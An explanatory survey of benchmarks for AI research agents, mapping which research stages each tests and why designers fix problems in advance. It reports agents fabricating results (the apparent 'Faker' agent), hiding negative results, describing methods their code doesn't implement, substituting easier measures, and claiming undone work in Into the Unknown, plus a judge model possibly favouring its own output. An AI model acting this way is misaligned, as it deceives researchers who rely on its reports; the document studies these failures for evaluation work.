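Other new benchmarks still set the measure of success in advance. FrontierBioML, which the company Valen Labs released in November 2026, consists of 25 machine learning tasks in biology. According to Toolome's *FrontierBioML* page, an agent works for up to about six hours and submits a program that makes predictions, which the graders compare with held-out experimental data. Even a benchmark that let agents choose their own metrics would test framing only if graders assessed whether the chosen metric suited the question.

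### Can anyone specify what makes a good problem?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that problem selection is hard to specify formally. A scientist choosing a problem considers its theoretical importance, whether anyone can solve it, what other scientists need, what resources are available and her own curiosity. Nobody has a formula for combining these. But AI systems learn by improving a number, so research that uses them drifts towards problems that are easy to measure.

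They compare this drift to the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. One of their examples is the search for better battery materials. The AI system MatterGen can propose materials that meet a given requirement, but people have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is currently holding the field back.

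Bisht and colleagues also cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics. This supports their claim about drift, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems choosing problems, because the scientists in the study chose the problems themselves.

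A skill can be learnable from examples even if it is impossible to specify. Nobody can write down a formula for good prose, yet language models learned to write by training on text. Choosing research problems might be learnable in the same way. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, using citations to indicate which paper in each pair had more impact. The model reportedly judged research ideas better than leading commercial models such as GPT-5.2.

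This reply shows that learning is possible without a formula, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about measurement. Citations are easy to count but tend to favour popular topics, so a model trained on them could learn to prefer whatever is popular. Expert preferences don't rely on citations, but they have the faults described above and take much longer to collect.

Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences. They accept that AI could work autonomously in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. Machine learning lies in between, since many experiments take hours, whereas making and testing a new material can take months. But fast checking helps mainly with solving problems rather than choosing them. Confirming that a proof is correct doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving, so their point about selection seems to apply to mathematics and machine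 learning too.

This argument is a good reason to distrust any single measure of problem selection, but it does not show that AI systems can't learn to choose problems well, or that nobody can test whether they do. Universities and funding agencies judge researchers' choices of problems without a formula, by combining several imperfect kinds of evidence.

### What remains untested

The labels in this table are an interpretation of the task designs. The table leaves out the last four stages, for which the tested model earns no marks in the main scores. "Joint" again means one mark covers several stages.

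| Stage | TASTE | rTaste | IdeaTaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Candidates supplied, choice scored (joint) | Scored (joint), starting from one paper | Scored (joint), within one area |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint, in the research plan) |
| Literature review | Open | Open | Scored (as citations) |
| Ideation | Supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored (as the approach) |
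| Experiment design | Supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint, in the research plan) |

These benchmarks test parts of problem selection, but none follows a choice long enough to show whether it was a good one. rTaste ends after a small experiment, and IdeaTaste at the proposal. Nobody has let an AI system choose a problem within a field, had capable researchers spend months on it, and compared the results with those from a problem that a person chose.

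There is also no fair comparison between agents and people at choosing problems. rTaste has no human participants. IdeaTaste uses published papers as its human standard, which leaves out the ideas that researchers abandoned. Those ideas might look more like the agents' weaker proposals.

The agents' choices have had no consequences either. In rTaste, every experiment ran no matter how low the agents ranked it, and they knew this. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it change its plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget. This would also test whether an agent knows when to drop a problem.

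Benchmarks are missing a test of how well agents frame a research problem. Such a test would give every agent the same vague question and have the same programmer carry out each agent's plan. Judges could then mark whether each result answered the original question.

No benchmark tests long-term agenda-setting, and there seems to be little experience with agents doing it. Kanke cites a May 2026 risk assessment by METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but that people remain central to AI development. Success on tasks this short is very weak evidence of an ability to plan over several years. A direct test would also be slow, and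 the model that set a five-year agenda would be long out of date by the time the agenda had succeeded or failed.

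## Suites built to cover the whole workflow

Suite designers can try to cover the whole research workflow by collecting a separate test for each stage, such as one for finding papers and one for running code. Alternatively, they can have an agent carry a single project from start to finish.

Separate tests measure how well an agent does each kind of work, but not whether it can combine them. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, the agents found relevant papers but then made little use of them, which a literature test alone would not have shown. Following an agent through a single project reveals such failures, but Jiang and colleagues found that early mistakes can make an agent look worse at the later stages than it is.

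### AstaBench

AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses both approaches. Nine of its 11 components are separate tests, and the two called E2E-Bench follow a project. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) describe its more than 2,400 problems as "spanning the entire scientific discovery process". The table gives the best score on each component in 2025. The third column is an interpretation of the task designs.

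| Component | What the agent does | Main stages | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench | Finds the papers that match a complicated query | Literature review | 39.7% |
| LitQA2-FullText-Search | Finds the paper that answers a biology question | Literature review | 90.7% |
| LitQA2-FullText | Answers multiple-choice biology questions from papers | Literature review | 82.7% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Writes a long answer with citations | Literature review | 88.7% |
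| ArxivDIGESTables-Clean | Compares a set of papers in a table | Literature review | 42.9% |
| SUPER-Expert | Gets a poorly documented repository to run an experiment | Implementation, running experiments | 41.1% |
| CORE-Bench-Hard | Reruns a paper's published code | Running experiments | 56.8% |
| DS-1000 | Fills in missing data science code | Implementation | 78.0% |
| DiscoveryBench | Finds a hypothesis that a dataset supports | Analysis, ideation | 33.7% |
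| E2E-Bench | Carries out a planned project and reports on it | Implementation to reporting | 70.5% |
| E2E-Bench-Hard | The same, with harder problems | Implementation to reporting | 68.2% |

Two tests of the same stage can differ greatly in difficulty. In LitQA2-FullText-Search, the agent succeeds if the right paper is among the 30 it returns. PaperFindingBench includes queries on which the institute's own search tool had performed poorly, and the best agent scored less than half as much on it as on LitQA2-FullText-Search.

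The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories: literature, code, data analysis and end-to-end projects. DS-1000 makes up 47% of the test problems but only about 8% of the overall score, because it is one of three tests in its category. DiscoveryBench makes up 12% of the problems but a quarter of the score, because it is the only test of data analysis. The highest overall score was 53.0%, achieved by Asta v0, an agent that combines several models.

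In the two end-to-end tests, the agent receives a research question about AI and detailed steps for investigating it. The agent submits a report, its code and any other outputs, such as datasets. An LLM judge then grades the submission against a rubric for that question. The table shows some of the results.

| Scaffold and model | E2E-Bench | E2E-Bench-Hard | Cost per E2E-Bench project |
|---|---|---|---|
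| Asta Panda, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% | 68.2% | $10.64 |
| Asta CodeScientist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 64.5% | $2.76 |
| Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 | 62.8% | 30.3% | $0.21 |
| Faker, GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 25.4% | $0.03 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 30.0% | 42.1% | $0.40 |

The rubric gives credit for each step, so a score of 70% does not mean that the agent finished 70% of its projects. No agent completed every step in more than 5% of its projects. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten about 3% of the time.

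Agents may also get partial credit for made-up results. Faker's name and its cost of three cents suggest that it invents its results. If so, its invented projects scored slightly higher on E2E-Bench than those of a general-purpose agent with GPT-5, although the margins of error overlap. The GPT-5 agent scored higher than Faker on the harder version.

All these results are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The limits on what the tasks cover are more lasting. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that E2E-Bench tests ideation and planning "only weakly", because its problems are so detailed. Its standard tools include a notebook for running code but no search engine for papers, so although the suite tests literature review thoroughly, it doesn't test it as part of a project.

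### AARRI-Bench

AARRI-Bench, from June 2026, consists of small tasks modelled on the work of a research intern. As Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe in *Act As a Real Researcher*, a team ranging from undergraduates to senior PhD students wrote 82 tasks based on their own experience. They looked for work that people find easy but agents often get wrong. The tasks fall into four groups, whose sizes follow from the reported success rates:

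- **Context (34 tasks):** judging work against what the field already knows, such as telling a real advance from a paper written to please reviewers.
- **Interaction (21 tasks):** using existing tools and working with people.
- **Hands-on (14 tasks):** writing code, setting up experiments and processing data.
- **Mindset (13 tasks):** thinking independently, such as disagreeing with an instruction or recognising a dead end.

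A test script decides whether the agent has passed. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 68.3% of the tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal scaffold. It passed 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code, both of which have more features. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple scaffolds may distract the model less, but it passed only three more tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent than in Hermes Agent, and five more than in Claude Code. Their main results include no human scores, so the claim that people find these tasks easy is based on the designers' judgment.

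Wang and colleagues also sort the tasks into four levels of autonomy. The highest level, with 13% of the tasks, is supposed to require "the ability to define problems autonomously". But every task comes with written instructions and a test script. An agent may have to interpret a vague instruction, which is a form of problem framing, but it cannot choose to study a different problem. The script can also reject a good answer that its author did not anticipate.

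The mindset tasks are a more useful addition. Choosing problems well includes recognising dead ends and dropping bad projects, but most of the suites described earlier give no credit for stopping.

### AutoResearchEval

AutoResearchEval follows each project from first idea to finished report. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They began with 5,878 scientific papers, divided each into seven parts, such as method and conclusion, and turned 100 of them into tasks. The tasks cover seven scientific fields, so many are not about machine learning.

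The agent sees only two of the seven parts. The "premise" summarises what earlier research had found, and the "tension" describes what it had left unexplained. In the invented project on long documents, the premise might be that attending to every word takes a lot of computation, and the tension that models seem to rely on only some of those words. The agent has to form a hypothesis, choose a method and carry out the study. In 30 of the tasks it also has a numerical target, while the other 70 are open-ended.

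Each run has six stages: planning, retrieval of earlier work, execution, analysis, writing, and the agent's review of its own report. Eight systems attempted each task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

The main result is a catalogue of 45 failure patterns. Experts built it by reading complete records of runs, including the code and data, and grouping every failure they noted. Three of the experts then labelled 50 runs independently and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. An AI judge that could open the files and run the code labelled all 800 runs. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a language model that read only the transcript.

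The judge found about 16 failures per run. These are some of the most common ones, along with the most common retrieval failure:

| Failure | Stage | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a serious flaw but keeping the conclusion | Review | 82.5% |
| Claiming too much and hiding negative results | Writing | 78.1% |
| Drawing a conclusion that the method does not support | Analysis | 77.5% |
| Describing a method that the code does not implement | Execution | 72.1% |
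| Testing a result in a way that could not fail | Execution | 69.0% |
| Replacing the required measure with an easier one | Planning | 68.1% |
| Searching too little of the literature | Retrieval | 54.9% |

In several of these failures, the agent does not connect two parts of a project, so testing each part separately would miss them. The agent's report may look convincing until someone compares it with the code. In 33.9% of runs, the agent found useful literature but did not use it in its experiments, much as in the shadow evaluations.

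In one run, an agent identified its main problem but did little to fix it. The score was the average improvement over a reference method on six sub-problems. The agent had beaten the reference on four of them, but a score of −12.1 on another brought the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this sub-problem as the main one in its log. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it had already beaten the reference, and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The average rose only to −1.96. Halving the shortfall on the worst sub-problem would have raised the average by about one point.

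Fei and colleagues conclude that the agents do not habitually check and revise their own work. They attribute this to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same failures appear in all eight systems. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, because each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code. Fei and colleagues also treat the most common failure as less certain, because it belongs to a group of patterns that experts found harder to judge.

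Engineering problems such as crashes made up only 7.9% of the failures. This figure depends partly on how finely the experts divided each kind of failure, since seven of the 45 patterns concern engineering. A crash that ends a project also counts the same as an exaggerated sentence, so the figure doesn't measure damage.

AutoResearchEval provides some of the most direct evidence on problem framing among these suites. Besides replacing the required measure, agents ran experiments that did not test their stated hypothesis in 52.5% of runs, and in 44.6% they set conditions for disproving it that no result could realistically meet. But the suite does not grade framing separately, and these counts don't show how good the agents' better framings were. The agents also did not choose their problems, since human researchers had already decided that the unexplained finding in each original paper was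 worth studying.

### ARE-bench: one request from a real project

Each ARE-bench task tests a single step in the middle of a researcher's own project. Lin and colleagues collected the recruited researchers' project folders and sessions with AI agents. For each of the 75 tasks, they picked one request, such as repairing a failed run or restructuring a paper, and restored the folder to its state just before the agent replied. They left in the outdated drafts, failed attempts and misleading file names. A folder contains 41 files on average.

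The agent gets a summary of the decisions that still apply from about ten earlier requests, followed by the current request and a description of the available tools. It doesn't see the earlier conversation itself.

The hidden checklists have 1,173 items, about 16 per task. Some items cover requirements the researcher never stated. Lin and colleagues drew these from the researcher's later complaints, but kept only those a competent person could have inferred at the time. They left out personal preferences. An agent can use any method that satisfies the items.

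Each model attempted every task three times. The main score is the share of attempts that passed every item, and the score for each stage is the share that passed every item in that stage. The table shows five of the seven models and the average for all seven.

| | GPT-6.1-Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi-K3 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole task** | 66.2% | 56.9% | 39.6% | 37.8% | 28.0% | 40.7% |
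| Survey | 88.5% | 84.6% | 79.5% | 78.2% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| Design | 73.2% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 58.5% | 48.0% | 59.5% |
| Data and environment | 90.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Code | 85.4% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Execution | 76.8% | 66.7% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Analysis | 86.3% | 79.4% | 76.5% | 60.8% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Writing | 80.6% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 67.7% | 47.3% | 61.9% |

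Passing every item is a strict standard. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 92.7% of the items in an average task, and 47 of its 76 failed attempts missed only one or two. How close those attempts came to success depends on which items they missed. A missing figure label is easy to fix, but using the wrong loss may require repeating the training run.

Design and execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. The comparison between stages is not entirely fair, because stages with more items per task give a model more chances to fail. Tasks that involve writing have nearly nine writing items on average, while tasks that involve data and environment have only about two items for that stage. Item counts cannot explain why execution was harder than code, since execution has fewer items per task. Analysis may be harder than its pass rate suggests, because that rate is almost the same as code's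 even though analysis has fewer than half as many items per task.

The ranking of the models changes from stage to stage. Kimi-K3 came third for code but last for writing, whereas Qwen3.8-Max came fourth overall but second for writing. A laboratory that tested only coding would therefore be misled about which model writes better papers. The changes at the top are less certain. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1-Sol by only 3.2 points in design, which is within the variation between rounds, and DeepSeek's five-point lead in data and environment amounts to one of the stage's 20 tasks.

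As described earlier, three models' pass rates fell from about 69% to between 28% and 40% when the checklist also covered earlier decisions and the project folder. Between 48.5% and 57.4% of each model's failed attempts met the immediate request and general professional standards but contradicted an earlier decision or ignored something in the files. A benchmark that starts each task with a clean folder and a complete set of instructions cannot detect these failures.

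Most failures involved incorrect work rather than missing work. At least 85% of each model's failed attempts contained a substantive error. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash planned to compare several methods without any rule for giving them equal computing budgets, so the experiment could not have shown which was best. Qwen3.8-27B cited research on one form of cell death while revising a review about another.

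These scores are weak evidence about large training runs, since only eight of the 75 tasks use a GPU. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who took part may be unrepresentative.

### Checking the claims of full coverage

Papers' comparison tables differ on which benchmarks cover the whole workflow. Wang and colleagues credit EXP-Bench with end-to-end tasks. Lin and colleagues credit AstaBench and AARRI-Bench with covering the research workflow, but not EXP-Bench. Lin and colleagues judge coverage by their own seven stages, so a suite can cover the "full research lifecycle" in their table without testing whether an agent can choose a problem.

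The next table instead compares the suites with the nine stages. Its labels are an interpretation, and "joint" again means one score covers several stages. For AutoResearchEval, "scored" means the judge counts failures at that stage. The table omits AARRI-Bench because Wang and colleagues sort its tasks by situation and autonomy, which do not correspond to stages.

| Stage | AstaBench, separate tests | AstaBench, end-to-end tests | AutoResearchEval | ARE-bench |
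|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Scored (joint) in open-ended tasks | Scored (joint) in some tasks |
| Literature review | Scored | Open | Scored | Scored (joint) |
| Ideation | Scored (joint) in DiscoveryBench | Mostly supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint) in some tasks |
| Experiment design | Supplied or open | Mostly supplied | Scored (joint) | Scored |
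| Implementation | Scored | Scored | Scored (joint) | Scored |
| Running experiments | Required | Scored (joint) | Scored (joint) | Scored |
| Analysis | Scored (joint) in DiscoveryBench | Scored (joint) | Scored | Scored |
| Reporting | Open | Scored (joint) | Scored | Scored |

ARE-bench scores seven stages of research, but no agent takes a project through all of them. An average task has checklist items from about three of them. AutoResearchEval follows whole projects, but it is better at revealing faults than at measuring the quality of successful work.

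### What a real request reveals about problem choice

The requests in ARE-bench come from real projects and weren't invented for a test, so they show what researchers are willing to hand over to an agent. Some are for help with problem selection, such as framing a problem or deciding whether to pursue it, but the single score for the survey stage doesn't show how well the agents handled them.

A researcher who asks for a training run to be repaired has usually already chosen her problem. Her request doesn't include the other problems she considered or her reasons for rejecting them. The checklist is also based on her intentions, so an agent that correctly told her the project was not worth finishing, and stopped there, would fail most of the items.

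Lin and colleagues chose requests in a way that makes early decisions even less likely to appear. They kept only work whose completion they could check, and they usually looked near the middle of a session. A small experiment suggests that tasks from the middle are harder. Across ten sessions, GLM-5.3 passed 91.6% of checklist items in those tasks, compared with 95.9% in tasks just before and 97.7% in tasks just after. But researchers probably make most of their decisions about what to study earlier in a session, or before they open one.

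The lack of requests to choose a problem is also hard to interpret. Researchers may not trust agents with the decision, may enjoy making it themselves, or may settle it in conversation with colleagues. To study how people choose problems, benchmark designers would need records of those conversations and of projects researchers decided not to start.

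## The combined map and why it concentrates on execution

The main benchmark suites test the stages of research unevenly. The table below labels each stage in 18 suites as supplied, open, required or scored. The labels are an interpretation of the task designs, not statements by the designers.

Reducing each label to one word loses some detail. A stage that the designers mostly supply counts as supplied, and a stage counts as scored even if its score also covers other stages. AstaBench, AutoResearchEval and ARE-bench contain several kinds of task, so a stage counts as scored if it is scored in some of their tasks. FIRE-Bench and EXP-Bench require only a short conclusion, which counts as required reporting. Nobody carries out the proposals in TASTE and IdeaTaste, so their last four stages are open. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations are left out because they so far cover only one and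 two research questions, respectively.

| Suite | Selection | Framing | Literature | Ideation | Design | Implementation | Running | Analysis | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open | Open | Required | Required | Open | Open |
| MLE-bench | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open | Open | Required | Required | Open | Open |
| RE-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open | Open | Required | Required | Open | Open |
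| PaperBench | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Supplied | Open |
| CORE-Bench, hard level | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Required | Open | Open |
| SUPER | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Supplied | Supplied | Required | Required | Open | Open |
| MLRC-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Required | Open | Required | Required | Open | Open |
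| ResearchGym | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Required | Open | Required | Required | Open | Open |
| FIRE-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open | Required | Required | Required | Scored | Required |
| EXP-Bench | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Required |
| TasteVal | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Scored | Scored | Supplied | Supplied | Scored | Open |
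| MLR-Bench | Required | Scored | Open | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| AstaBench | Supplied | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| AutoResearchEval | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| ARE-bench | Supplied | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored |
| TASTE | Scored | Supplied | Open | Supplied | Supplied | Open | Open | Open | Open |
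| rTaste | Scored | Scored | Open | Scored | Scored | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Open |
| IdeaTaste | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Scored | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The next table counts the labels. Its last two columns show how many suites require or score each stage, grouped by release date.

| Stage | Supplied | Open | Required | Scored | Required or scored, 2023–2025 (10 suites) | Required or scored, 2026 (8 suites) |
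|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | 14 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Problem framing | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Literature review | 1 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ideation | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Experiment design | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Implementation | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Running experiments | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Analysis | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Reporting | 0 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

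Fourteen of the 18 suites require or score running experiments, and 13 require or score implementation. Only four require or score problem selection, and three of those four, TASTE, rTaste and IdeaTaste, are in the table because they test it. Of the other 15 suites, only MLR-Bench requires the agent to choose a problem, and none scores the choice.

MLR-Bench is also the only one of the 18 in which the same agent must both choose a problem and carry out the research. But MLR-Bench ran the experimental stages on only ten of its 201 tasks, so there is very little evidence on how an agent's choice of problem relates to the finished work.

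The newer suites are less concentrated on execution. Two of the ten from 2023 to 2025 require or score experiment design, compared with six of the eight from 2026. Even without the three problem-choice benchmarks, four of the five remaining 2026 suites do.

The stages that most suites neglect fall into two groups. Designers usually supply selection and framing, so the agent makes no choice to grade, and scoring these stages needs a new task. Designers usually leave literature review and reporting open, and often analysis too. An agent may do this work anyway, and someone could grade it afterwards from the records of the run, as Fei and colleagues did for AutoResearchEval, so scoring these stages may need only a new grader.

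### A wider count

Kong and colleagues list benchmarks for the whole research process, including many that test a single skill. Their list has 52 entries but only 51 benchmarks, because PaperBench appears twice.

| Stage in the inventory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Idea generation | 7 |
| Literature review | 6 |
| Coding and experiments | 20 |
| Tables and figures | 6 |
| Paper writing | 3 |
| Peer review | 3 |
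| Rebuttal and revision | 3 |
| Dissemination | 2 |
| More than one phase | 2 |

Coding and experiments is again the largest group, with 38% of the inventory's entries. But a quarter of the entries test ideas or literature review, including IdeaBench and LitSearch, which tests whether a system can find relevant papers. The map of 18 suites makes literature review look more neglected than it is, because it leaves out tests that cover only literature review. Only seven of the 18 suites appear in the inventory.

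The inventory also lists most benchmarks under one stage, which hides some of their coverage. AstaBench and MLR-Bench are listed under coding and experiments, although AstaBench also tests literature review and MLR-Bench scores ideas and writing. Some entries in the same group are only loosely about machine learning research. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported problems in software, and LAB-Bench covers biology.

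The wider count still leaves a gap at the start of a project, because the inventory has no category for choosing a problem. Its descriptions of the seven idea benchmarks mention qualities such as novelty, feasibility and impact. A test of impact could partly test problem choice, since an idea for an unimportant problem is unlikely to have much impact, but impact also depends on the method, and the two would be hard to separate. The survey's July 2026 version predates TASTE, rTaste and IdeaTaste.

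### Three published tables

Benchmark papers often include a table that compares the new benchmark with earlier ones. The tables by Garikaparthi, Zhang, Lin and their colleagues overlap enough to compare, although their columns measure different properties:

- Garikaparthi and colleagues record whether a benchmark is open-ended or creative, and whether it forms a closed loop from ideas to execution.
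- Zhang and colleagues record whether its tasks require the agent to propose a method.
- Lin and colleagues record whether the suite covers the research workflow, meaning all seven of their stages from survey to writing.

| Suite | Creative | Closed loop | Method proposal | Research workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | No | No | Some tasks | Not listed |
| MLE-bench | Partly | No | Some tasks | No |
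| RE-Bench | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| MLRC-Bench | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| ResearchGym | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No |
| MLR-Bench | Yes | No | Not listed | Not listed |
| AstaBench | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

The clearest disagreement is over RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench. Zhang and colleagues say every task in both requires the agent to propose a method, while Garikaparthi and colleagues call both only partly creative. Some of the disagreement arises because the columns measure different things. An agent can propose a method that is not very creative. The map of 18 suites marks ideation as open in RE-Bench and required in MLRC-Bench, because known techniques seem to be enough in most RE-Bench environments, whereas a top MLRC-Bench score means matching the winner of a research competition.

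Garikaparthi and colleagues are also inconsistent about RE-Bench. Their introduction lists it among closed-loop benchmarks that need too much computing, but their table gives it a cross for closed loop. MLR-Bench gets the same cross despite appearing under the heading "Closed-Loop Research". In both cases, their label seems to depend on the point they are making.

Another disagreement is over whether MLRC-Bench can be kept up to date. Zhang and colleagues present it as a benchmark that will grow with new competitions, and in their table it is the only one with a tick for continual updates. Garikaparthi and colleagues give it a cross in their column for benchmarks that can be updated.

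Each table makes its authors' benchmark look best. ResearchGym is the only benchmark with every property in its own table, and ARE-bench is the only one with all four properties in its own. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because a comparison table is supposed to show why the field needs another benchmark. But authors choose both the columns and the ticks, so it's safer to treat these tables as arguments and check the task designs.

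Zhang and colleagues divide research into four stages. In their table, they leave two of these, problem identification and experiment design, blank for their own benchmark, MLRC-Bench, and for every other suite that scores performance. They explain that earlier work covered these stages, but that judging an idea or a paper can be subjective. They chose to test proposing and implementing methods because they could measure the results objectively.

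### Why designers fix the problem

Their explanation is part of a more general argument about grading, which has three premises:

1. A benchmark needs cheap, repeatable grading.
2. Cheap, repeatable grading needs a known target.
3. A known target fixes the problem in advance.

If all three are true, a benchmark cannot let the agent choose its own problem.

The first premise follows mostly from the amount of grading involved. Lin and colleagues tested seven models three times on 75 tasks, producing 1,575 pieces of work and up to 24,633 pass-or-fail verdicts. At two minutes per verdict, a human expert would need up to about 820 hours to grade them, and every new model would add more. Grading also has to be repeatable, or a new model might score higher only because its grader was more generous. Shadow evaluations show that tests can be useful without quick grading, but two research questions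 are too few to rank models.

"Known target" in the second premise can mean a known answer or a known measure of success. PaperBench and FIRE-Bench have known answers, because a paper has already reported them. RE-Bench has only a measure, and an agent can beat METR's best known solution. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FunSearch, in which a language model proposes computer programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch made new advances in mathematics, so there was no known answer to compare its output with. Grading can therefore be cheap without a known answer, provided that a program can check the result.

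The second premise is, strictly speaking, false, because an LLM judge can grade cheaply without a known answer or a measure of success. MLR-Bench and rTaste both rely on such judges. But their marks may not be trustworthy. In MLRC-Bench, agents' solutions generally did worse than the baseline on objective measures, yet o1 often rated them more favourably. Kong and colleagues call idea generation the "least verifiable" of the stages that produce a contribution, because an idea's value depends on experiments nobody has run yet. More accurately, cheap grading usually needs a measure of success set in advance if people are to trust it.

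The shortage of trustworthy checks also affects AI systems that carry out research outside benchmarks. Ding and colleagues examined 24 such systems. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% reported any method for checking that the systems' findings were new. The 38% figure is rough because the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about released files. The gap still suggests that producing research is easier to automate than checking it.

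The third premise depends on how broad the measure is. If the measure is how accurately a program recognises ten species of bird, the agent has almost no choice of problem, but if it is how well a language model performs after a fixed amount of training, the agent can choose to work on the data, the model's structure or the training method. A broad measure would test the choice of a smaller problem within a larger one, but not the judgement that the larger problem is worth working on.

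The argument explains why designers supply selection and framing, but not why so many leave literature review open. A program can easily check whether an agent found the right papers, and the inventory includes several benchmarks that test this skill. A more likely reason is that suites such as MLE-bench and ResearchGym base the score on performance alone. A good literature search raises the score only if it leads to a better result, so designers don't need to assess it separately.

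### What designers leave out

Designers' rules for choosing tasks illustrate the grading argument. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that major conferences in 2025 had selected for talks or special recognition. They had GPT-5 record facts about each paper, such as whether its evaluation was objective and how much GPU memory it needed, and checked 100 of these records by hand. They then removed surveys and theory and analysis papers, along with papers that had no public code or data or that needed a large GPU. People read the remaining 90 papers (6.5%) and chose five, partly because their results could be checked objectively.

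Garikaparthi and colleagues say they excluded theory and analysis because judging such work is subjective and often requires experts, who are hard to recruit in large numbers. They call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks, since every grader has to reproduce the original paper's evaluation. Computing limits and missing code also contributed to the drop from 1,387 papers to five, as did the team's preference for a few detailed tasks over many small ones.

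Zhang and colleagues excluded some competitions from MLRC-Bench because they relied on qualitative judgments, were too old, lacked usable data or evaluation code, put too little emphasis on new algorithms, or had become easy for modern models.

For ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues accepted part of a researcher's session only if it had evidence of what the researcher required, a reasonably difficult task, goals they could reconstruct, and an outcome they could check from the record. Some open-ended work can meet the last condition, because the checklists accept any valid solution, but other requests are hard to include. If a researcher asks whether her project is worth another year, the session record is unlikely to contain the answer.

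These rules limit the kinds of research that benchmarks cover as well as the stages. A study that explains why an existing method works may involve careful experiments and a lot of code, but it would not pass ResearchGym's filters. Suites that task agents with improving a metric therefore measure their ability to build better methods more than their ability to explain existing ones. FIRE-Bench and EXP-Bench partly correct this by testing agents on questions about how models behave, but the answers come from published papers.

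### Grading open problems: Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tests the second premise directly, because its benchmark problems have no known answers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, suggested research that would build on their own papers. Their suggestions became 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. For each problem, an agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and a direction to follow. It has to do the research and write a new paper.

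The scientists also stated what a successful paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The rubrics cover three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the agent did not invent results or make claims that its records do not support.
- **Completeness:** the paper and code contain everything the task asked for.
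- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A grading agent answers a list of questions for each condition. The score for a condition is

p = questions passed / questions asked

and a submission is valid only if p equals 1 for all three. Lee and colleagues also report a looser version that accepts 0.9. The task description tells the agent about all the conditions, so an agent cannot fail just because it misjudged what the scientist wanted.

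Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. In 114, the agent failed the integrity condition, usually by claiming work it had not done, describing methods that did not match its code, or reporting numbers that contradicted its own records. Only three agents passed this condition on any problem: GPT-6 Astra on 11, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work.

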